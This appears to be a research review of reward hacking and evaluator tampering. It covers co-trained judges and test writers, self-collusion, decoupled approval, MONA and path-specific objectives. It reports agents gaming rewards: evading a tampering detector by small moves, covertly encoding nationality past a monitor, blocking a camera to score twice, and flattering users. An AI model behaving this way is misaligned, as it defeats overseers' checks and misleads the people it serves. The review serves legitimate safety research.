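Shapers trained only against plain learners can do badly against each other. In the game of chicken, two earlier methods trained this way kept driving straight, which works only if the opponent yields. Lee and colleagues' agent didn't yield, so most games ended in a crash, the worst outcome for both players.

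Anticipating how the other side will learn therefore tends to support cooperation when both sides can retaliate and there is something to gain by cooperating. When only one side has this foresight, the result depends mostly on the game. The side without it shared the benefits in the stag hunt, got a smaller share in the LOLA experiments and lost almost everything to the language-model shaper. A person who gradually adjusts to a product is usually closer to the side without foresight, because the company can observe millions of users and plan over months, while each user sees only their own experience. Users can still leave or complain, but this protects them only if they notice what they are learning from the product.

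## Judges and test writers trained alongside the model

Like a frozen reward model, a fixed judge becomes less reliable as training changes the policy's outputs, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards. Also, if every answer to a question meets all of the judge's criteria, the answers get the same score, and a policy gradient that compares them with each other gets no training signal from them.

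Retraining a reward model on fresh preference labels helps with both problems but requires a steady supply of them. Some developers instead train a second model alongside the policy, mostly on data the two produce together. This model can be a judge, a test writer or a writer of rubrics (lists of grading criteria). The second model also needs up-to-date examples. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that a rubric writer improved more when trained on the current policy's answers, and could get worse when it kept training on an earlier policy's.

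### A task writer, a solver and a judge

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, trained one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in three roles. A task writer produces a factual question with a reference answer, a solver searches Wikipedia to answer it, and a judge marks the answer right or wrong. Training updates one role at a time:

- The task writer earns more when the judge's marks are mixed. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the solver's answers, the reward is the entropy $-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is one half.
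- The judge earns 1 if its verdict matches a stored reference verdict and 0 if not.
- The solver earns the judge's mark.

The entropy reward favours questions that the solver sometimes gets right, but it doesn't distinguish hard questions from ones the judge marks inconsistently. If the solver answers a question correctly 80% of the time and the judge marks it accurately, the task writer earns a reward of 0.72. It earns 1 for an unanswerable question that the judge marks at random. A filter drops questions whose reference answers the judge tends to reject, but the filter relies on the same judge.

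Sun and colleagues compared three ways of treating the judge, and report the results only as curves:

| Training for the judge | Result |
|---|---|
| None | By the third cycle, the task writer produced extremely hard or unsolvable questions, the judge's marks on them were close to random, and the solver stopped improving |
| On the system's own data | Much less exploitation, and the solver improved for longer before levelling off |
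| On its own data, plus some real data in the third cycle | Higher test accuracy than with its own data alone |

The real data amounted to 1% of the training set of Search-R1, an earlier search agent, and GPT-4o-mini supplied wrong answers for contrast. The judge with no training of its own still changed during training because it shares parameters with the other two roles, which were trained.

It's less clear why the system's own data helped. The paper says that rule-based verification grounds the judge's training, but in its procedure, the stored verdicts are the judge's own earlier marks. Training on these can make the judge more consistent but can't reveal its mistakes. The judge's accuracy on a separate test still rose each round, perhaps because it uses the same search skills as the solver. In an early experiment, a solver trained with a judge that shared its parameters also did better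 than one judged by a fixed copy of the original model.

Search-R1, which had real training data, led at first but then declined, and the full system eventually outperformed it. Two other self-play methods stopped improving from the third round.

### Opposed rewards for code and tests

Running a program is a stronger check than a judge's opinion. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests that break it. The test model reads each candidate program and writes sets of five tests, each with a function call and the result that a correct program should return. The system runs each call on a reference solution, corrects any wrong expected result, and discards duplicates and calls that crash.

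For each problem, the system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed. Let $h$ be the share of these old tests that a program passes, $n$ the share of new tests it passes, and $v$ the share of new tests that were valid as written. When there are old tests, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{code}} = \tfrac12(h+n), \qquad R_{\text{test}} = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac14(h-n+1).$$

Suppose a program passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, all of which are valid. The code model receives a reward of 0.60 and the test model 0.85. If the new tests were so easy that the program passed them all, the code model would receive 0.90 and the test model 0.70. Easy tests lower the test model's reward by 0.15, but a single model that received both rewards would gain 0.15 in total.

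Wang, Yan and colleagues call this self-collusion and prevent it by using separate models to write the code and the tests. The usual alternative is to have one model do both but hide the code while it writes tests, which makes the tests more generic. A single model could also avoid the problem if training credited each test only with the test reward. The experiments don't measure how often collusion occurs, because the single model used for comparison can't see the code.

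The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Fixed tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model, code hidden | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1's lead over fixed tests is about one point at most. The paper describes the fixed tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, which its creators call a synthetic dataset. The comparison therefore may not show how Code-A1 would fare against tests that people wrote.

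Better tests seem to matter more than continual adaptation. When the researchers trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of tests from the fully trained test model, it averaged 56.75, almost as high as with joint training. Hiding the code from the test model lowered the average to 55.00, and removing the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78. Opposed learners can end up cycling through the same behaviors, and the old tests discourage this because a program that reintroduces an old bug loses reward.

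### Judges for open-ended answers

Essays and medical advice can't be tested by running them, as programs can, so systems that train on them need another source of labels. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a challenger to write tasks on which a solver scores badly. Its judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. The solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, because only the solver practises answering. An answer assembled from solved subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

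These labels don't depend on the judge's scores, but they can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels in the first round and about 66% later. It agreed with only 21.1% of the subtask labels at first, and with more than half only from the fourth round on, so most of the subtask labels used early in the judge's training were wrong.

Starting from Qwen3-4B, J-Zero raised the average score from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. R-Zero, which rewards agreement with the majority of the solver's answers, reached 49.6 and 12.7. With a frozen judge, a public reward model already trained on preference data, J-Zero improved about as much as the full version for three rounds and then levelled off at 52.7 and 16.4. That is about four-fifths of the full version's gain on the checkable benchmarks and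 three-fifths of its gain on the open-ended ones.

In *EvoRubrics* (2026), Ding, Huang and colleagues train a policy and a rubric writer on medical questions. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges whether an answer meets each criterion. The rubric writer's reward depends equally on how widely its rubric spreads the scores, how varied the criteria are, how closely they resemble a rubric prepared in advance, and how much revision improves the policy's answers, as scored by that prepared rubric. On hard medical questions, the smaller of two policies rose from 23.8% of the available points to 36.6%, compared with 27.8% after training on the prepared rubrics alone. Training with a frozen rubric writer gave a result in between.

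*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both policy and rubric writer. Training switches from the policy to rubric writing when too many groups of answers get nearly identical high scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. This method averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, which alternates every 50 steps, and 71.0 for training on fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1.

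| System | What the judging side earns reward for | When each side updates | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic self-learning | Matching stored verdicts | One role at a time | A little real data, in one version |
| Code-A1 | Valid tests that the code fails | Both at every step | Reference solutions |
| J-Zero | Ranking pairs in the expected order | Challenger for 5 steps, solver for 15, judge for 8 | A public reward model as the starting judge |
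| EvoRubrics | Spread, variety, similarity to prepared rubrics, and better revisions | Both at every step | Prepared rubrics and an outside judge |
| Reward-adaptive co-evolution | Separating stored pairs of answers | When scores bunch together or rubrics stop improving | A small frozen judge |

### How both sides can settle on the same error

In all five systems, each update treats the other side as fixed. None adds a shaping term like LOLA's, so no gradient step reinforces an answer for making the judge more lenient later. An outer loop could still favor answers that have this effect, for example if a developer chose among training runs by the co-trained judge's scores.

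A shared error can develop without such steering. Suppose a judge is trained to match its own verdicts and accepts one kind of wrong answer with probability $v$. Accepting the answer then earns an average reward of $v$ and rejecting it earns $1-v$, so if $v$ is above one half, training makes the judge accept it more often. The solver also learns to produce more of these answers. Both rewards rise, and neither reward favors correcting the error.

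If a share $a$ of the verdicts comes from an outside source that is always right, accepting earns $(1-a)v$ and rejecting earns $(1-a)(1-v)+a$. Rejecting earns more when

$$a > 1 - \frac{1}{2v}.$$

The required share is about 2% when $v$ is 0.51, 17% when it is 0.6 and 44% when it is 0.9. Fewer outside labels are therefore needed before the error becomes established, and they help only if they cover this kind of answer. Sun and colleagues recommend adding real data late in training, but they don't compare this with adding it early.

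A robotics experiment shows a similar failure. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), Huang, Wan and colleagues trained a robot arm on attempts that a classifier had labelled successful, and retrained the classifier on its own labels. In one round, the classifier labelled 65 of 196 failed attempts as successful.

Chen and colleagues' rubric reward can also preserve mistakes. When an old rubric barely separated two answers, the reward is higher if a new rubric separates them further in the same direction. Suppose the old rubric gave a wrong answer 0.62 and a right one 0.60. A new rubric that scores them 0.70 and 0.60 gets the maximum reward of 1, while one that reverses those scores, and so ranks the answers correctly, gets −1. These mistakes can't have dominated, because the trained rubrics scored 49.2 on RewardBench 2, a test with known better answers, compared with 46.0 for EvoLM's.

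Opposed rewards remove the benefit of agreeing, but two models can still make the same mistake about a problem. If both treat the median of four numbers as the lower of the middle two, the incorrect code will pass the tests. Code-A1's reference solution would expose this error.

Ding and colleagues tested a version without the prepared rubrics, in which the rubric writer earns reward when revised answers score better on its own rubric. This favours criteria that are easy to satisfy, such as including a reminder to see a doctor.

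| Training of the smaller policy | HealthBench (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.75 | 45.67 | 7.50 | 38.76 |
| Fixed prepared rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 6.04 | 32.50 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.74 | 53.92 |
| EvoRubrics without prepared rubrics | 34.00 | 41.70 | 6.55 | 34.47 |

Without the prepared rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the benchmark it trained on, but got worse on the other three. A shared error would produce this pattern, but training on fixed prepared rubrics had the same effect, so narrow training data could also explain it. Each result comes from one run. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so its errors wouldn't show up in the scores.

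### What outside checks catch and cost

Code-A1 checks programs reliably by running them, but this requires a reference solution for each of its 9,688 training problems. An accurate reward also doesn't guarantee that the model improves on new problems. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a small model to write code, using unit test results as the reward. In a second version, they also trained the same adjustable weights to compare programs and repair failing ones.

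After five rounds, the second version had drifted about 34 times as far from the original model as the first. Its pass rate on training problems kept rising and reached 70% in the sixth round, but in the fifth it solved 77.1% of the problems in the held-out HumanEval benchmark, compared with 79.6% for both the original model and the first version. That is a difference of about four problems in a single run, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than the evidence of drift. Most of the extra training was also repair rather than judging.

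Human labels apply to more tasks than execution does, but people must keep supplying them as the policy changes. Using an existing reward model, as J-Zero does, avoids new labelling but keeps that model's errors. Labels for the training tasks also can't show whether an improvement holds under other conditions. When Huang and colleagues retrained the judge in a driving simulation on true labels instead of its own, its first-round overestimate of the gain in an unseen city fell from 0.095 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, even a perfectly accurate judge of the training data would have kept 8 of 15 policies that did worse in the new city.

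The proposed remedy is a sealed judge, whose data the training process can't access. The old and new policies are tested under the same hidden conditions, and the new one replaces the old only if a statistical test confirms an improvement. The test is designed to have at most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that is no better. It accepted 11 of 12 driving policies with known gains and none of 59 with known losses. Driving performance rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the sealed judge decided, and to 0.649 when the training judge did. The benefit was less clear for the robot arm, where the training judge's choices led to slightly larger gains than the sealed judge's from familiar starting positions, but smaller gains from new ones.

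Using a sealed judge requires extra evaluation, and the test rejects some real improvements because it can't confirm them in time. The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so 20 rounds could include one wrong decision on average. In these simulations, the sealed judge could calculate the true score, but for medical advice it would have to be a person or another model. If it missed the same errors as the training judge, the test could confirm a false gain.

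## Training rules that remove the reward for influencing the evaluator

Sealing off an evaluator works only if the training process can't influence it. A company can't seal off a chatbot's users, because they have to read the replies they rate. Some researchers therefore accept that a system will influence its evaluator, but they change the training rule so that the influence earns no reward.

### Decoupled approval

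In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study systems that learn from approval. Approval is a person's judgement of how good an action is, including its later consequences. Because this judgement covers later consequences, training needs to maximise only the approval of the current action. But taking an action can change the judgement. For example, an assistant that regularly asks users how satisfied they are could raise its score by making them easier to satisfy.

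Their rule samples two actions independently from the current policy. The system takes action $a$, while the evaluator judges action $k$. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the approval that $k$ deserves and $c(a)$ is the amount by which taking $a$ shifts the evaluator's score, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c(a))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

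The last term splits into a product because $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its second factor is zero, so the distortion cancels as a baseline does. In an ordinary policy gradient, the evaluator judges the action taken, so $k = a$. The extra term is then $\mathbb{E}[c(a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]$, which pushes the policy towards the actions that distort the score most.

In one of the paper's examples, a good action deserves approval of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but taking the tampering action adds 10 to any score the evaluator gives. Suppose a logistic policy tampers with probability $p = 0.5$. Each contribution in the table is the observed score times the gradient of the log-probability of the action the evaluator judges. That gradient is $+0.5$ for the tampering action and $-0.5$ for the good action.

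| Action taken | Action judged | Observed score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | −0.5 |
| Good | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Good | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5.0 |

Under decoupled approval, all four rows are equally likely and their average is −0.25, so tampering becomes rarer. The ordinary gradient uses only the first and last rows, which average +2.25. In 100 runs from random starting points, training with the decoupled policy gradient produced a policy that mostly favoured the good action in 95 runs, while training with the ordinary gradient never did.

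The cancellation holds only on average, so decoupling makes training noisier. Even with the mean score subtracted as a baseline, this example needs about 400 samples before the average update is two standard errors from zero.

It also holds only for one policy at a time. If a developer pools equal amounts of data from a version that tampers 20% of the time and one that tampers 80%, the second version inflates more scores and contributes more of the judged tampering actions. Tampering then averages 6.8 in the pooled data and the good action 4.2, although $a$ and $k$ were independent within each version. Uesato and colleagues found a similar effect with Q-learning, which averages over past updates. Q-learning mostly favoured the good action in 15 of 100 runs, compared with 98 after they gave more weight to updates for actions the policy rarely submits for judgement.

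### Tests in a simulated 3D world

In the main experiment, an agent collects apples in a room. The distance between two blocks encodes the score the agent observes, so it can change the observed score by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed and true scores ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
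| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

About 6% of episodes probably involve accidental tampering, since the agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks. Tampering fell to this level with decoupling, but most of the drop came from switching to approval and a one-step horizon. An agent with a one-step horizon has no reason to look for the blocks, although it will push them if it passes them on the way to an apple.

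When training penalises only the influence that someone can recognise, an agent can learn to tamper in ways that go unnoticed. The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule works with human judgements. In a second task, where the evaluator also disapproved of tampering, policies trained with policy gradients on approval tampered in only 1% of episodes with or without decoupling, which suggests that decoupling matters most when the evaluator doesn't recognise tampering.

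### Where decoupling fails

The proof assumes that taking $a$ shifts the scores of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if taking it raises the approval of that same action in particular. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the evaluator is judging tampering. Its average score is then $10p$, and the decoupled update is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(10p-1).$$

Tampering becomes rarer if $p$ starts below 0.1 and more common if $p$ starts above 0.1. The same happens when users acquire a taste for flattery, because flattery raises their opinion only of flattering replies.

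Influence that lasts into later rounds still cancels if it raises every later score by the same amount. But if it changes which actions people prefer, later updates follow the new preferences, even though no update rewarded the system for creating them. An outer loop can also restore the reward for influence. In the two-action example, a version that tampers half the time has an average observed score of 5.5, while one that never tampers scores 1, so a developer who compares versions by their scores will choose the one that tampers.

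The evaluator must also be able to judge an action that never happened. This requires predicting the action's consequences, which is harder than reporting on an experience.

A chatbot's thumbs buttons don't provide this kind of judgement, because users rate only the reply they see. The company would have to generate two replies to each message, show one in the conversation and collect a judgement of the other. But the user would have to read the second reply to judge it, and flattery can sway them as much in a rating form as in a chat. The distortion would then depend on $k$ and would no longer cancel. A separate rater might be less affected by praise directed at the user, but would know less about what the user needs.

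Decoupling is better suited to actions that take effect when the system carries them out, such as deleting a file or sending an email. A person can assess a description of the email before anyone receives it.

### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

A system can also influence its evaluator over several steps, by doing something early that makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. Rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier actions, so training gives the system no reason to set up a later reward in a way the overseer doesn't anticipate.

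The MONA paper tested its method with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems. The model first wrote tests, which another model checked for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the code then earns 1 for passing all of the easy tests but 0.6 for passing 60% of the thorough ones. An ordinary policy gradient credits the test-writing step with totals of 1.1 and 0.7, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases.

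Ordinary training produced trivial tests. The model trained this way earned more observed reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same reward signals and differed only in which steps those signals counted towards. In the example with invented numbers, MONA removes the reward for easy tests without adding one for thorough tests, so thorough tests would have to come from the model's existing habits or a better overseer. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the result harder to apply to normal training.

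In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. Changing the stated nationality sharply reduced this model's score but didn't affect the score of the model trained with MONA, which stayed near the best possible without using nationality.

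The third test is a grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with a box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original study's released data. An agent trained with an ordinary policy gradient blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. An agent trained with MONA never did this, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

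### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

Under MONA, the overseer's foresight limits what the system can learn. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played one move that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would struggle to learn such a move, because an overseer who didn't understand it wouldn't approve it. They prove that MONA can find the best policy if the overseer's forecasts are ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts equal the reward the expert would go on to earn. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they considered those systems' failures easier to detect and fix.

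The forecast also must not depend on the action's actual effects. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers replaced the forecast with the actual decision of a frozen copy of the model. The model that rewrote the applications again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. A user's rating given after reading a persuasive reply has the same weakness.

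MONA can't prevent sycophancy in a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, so it wouldn't have helped in the simulated therapy chats. It could help against a chatbot that builds a user's attachment over many conversations, if the overseer judges each reply by its foreseeable effect on the user rather than by whether the user comes back.

Human forecasts for every step would be expensive, so a developer would probably train a model to supply them. Heath tried this in the camera test with classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended or tampering behaviour. The best run had no tampering, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to tamper, so the result doesn't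 yet show that learned approval is safe.

### Excluding one causal route

MONA ignores all later rewards, including those that a system earns honestly. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, exclude only reward that arrives through a chosen causal route, such as a change in the user's opinions. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to manipulate. If $Z$ is the delicate part and $S$ is everything else, an ordinary objective scores action $a$ by $R(S_a, Z_a)$, the reward when both develop as they would after $a$. A path-specific objective scores it by

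$$R(S_a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed after a default action $\bar a$.

For the simulated left-wing reader in Kasirzadeh and Evans's study, starting with one right-wing article raises the expected total over 30 recommendations from 12 clicks to 12.86. If the objective holds the reader's interests at their original level, the same sequence is expected to get only 11.7 clicks, so provoking the reader no longer increases the total.

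A system trained this way can still respond to changes it didn't aim for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, while a path-specific agent takes the long path because its objective treats the person's position as fixed. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Similarly, a chatbot trained this way wouldn't try to make a user dependent, but it could still take advantage of a user who became dependent anyway.

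Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval is a special case of path-specific objectives, in which the process that produces the feedback is the delicate part and the default action is another sample from the current policy. They also tested these objectives in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, changing the outer loop to select recommenders by the clicks they would have earned had they not influenced readers' preferences. Preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see.

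The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions, but consider stability hard to prove.

The objective is also difficult to estimate, because nobody can observe a reader who saw one series of articles but whose opinions developed as if they had seen another. A developer therefore needs a simulation or strong assumptions. Carroll and colleagues group this approach with natural-shifts reward, so even with a perfect estimate it can also push Derek into becoming a poet.

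### Removing or adding foresight about influence

Gauthier and colleagues use "myopic" to describe the flaw in standard training, whereas in MONA myopia is the remedy. The two proposals partly address different reactions. MONA removes the standard gradient's credit for later rewards within an episode, while foresighted policy optimisation adds credit for changes in the reward model across updates. A developer could in principle do both. The disagreement is about whether training should ever give a system credit for changing its evaluator.

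One argument for removing this credit is that the method works even if nobody recognises harmful influence. The response term rewards any change in the evaluator that raises the score, including changes the developer would object to but hasn't noticed. Penalties may not be enough, as the agent that learned to evade the tampering detector shows. The argument holds if the evaluator doesn't drift harmfully when the system has no incentive to cause drift, and if no outer loop restores that incentive.

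The argument for adding foresight is that a system without an incentive to influence people still influences them. Its training doesn't account for the effect, so errors can build up, as they do when a reward model retrains on the replies that exploit it. Foresight helps only if the developer estimates the reaction well and a higher score after the reaction means a better result. That is more plausible for a reward model retrained on accurate labels than for a person whose opinions are changing.

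None of these papers compares the two approaches on the same task, but the flattery example from the start can serve as a small test. In case A users tire of flattery, and in case B they come to like it. The path-specific rule in the table scores replies by users' taste before they had seen any flattery, so a flattering reply scores 0.9 in case A and 0.5 in case B, compared with 0.6 for a candid one.

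| Training rule | Case A: flattery after training | Case B: flattery after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient | 50% | None from a start below 25%, otherwise 100% |
| Gradient with response term | 25% | None from a start below 12.5%, otherwise 100% |
| Path-specific, original taste | 100% | None from any start |

(Starts exactly at a threshold are left out.)

The path-specific rule is the only one that reliably avoids flattery in case B. In case A it is the worst of the three, because it also ignores users' growing annoyance, and the average reward falls to 0.30.

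A developer could combine this rule with the response term by counting users' annoyance and excluding their acquired taste. But the chatbot caused both changes in opinion, and the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which should count. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to treat as "delicate" a complicated ethical decision, and the developer has to make it before training starts.
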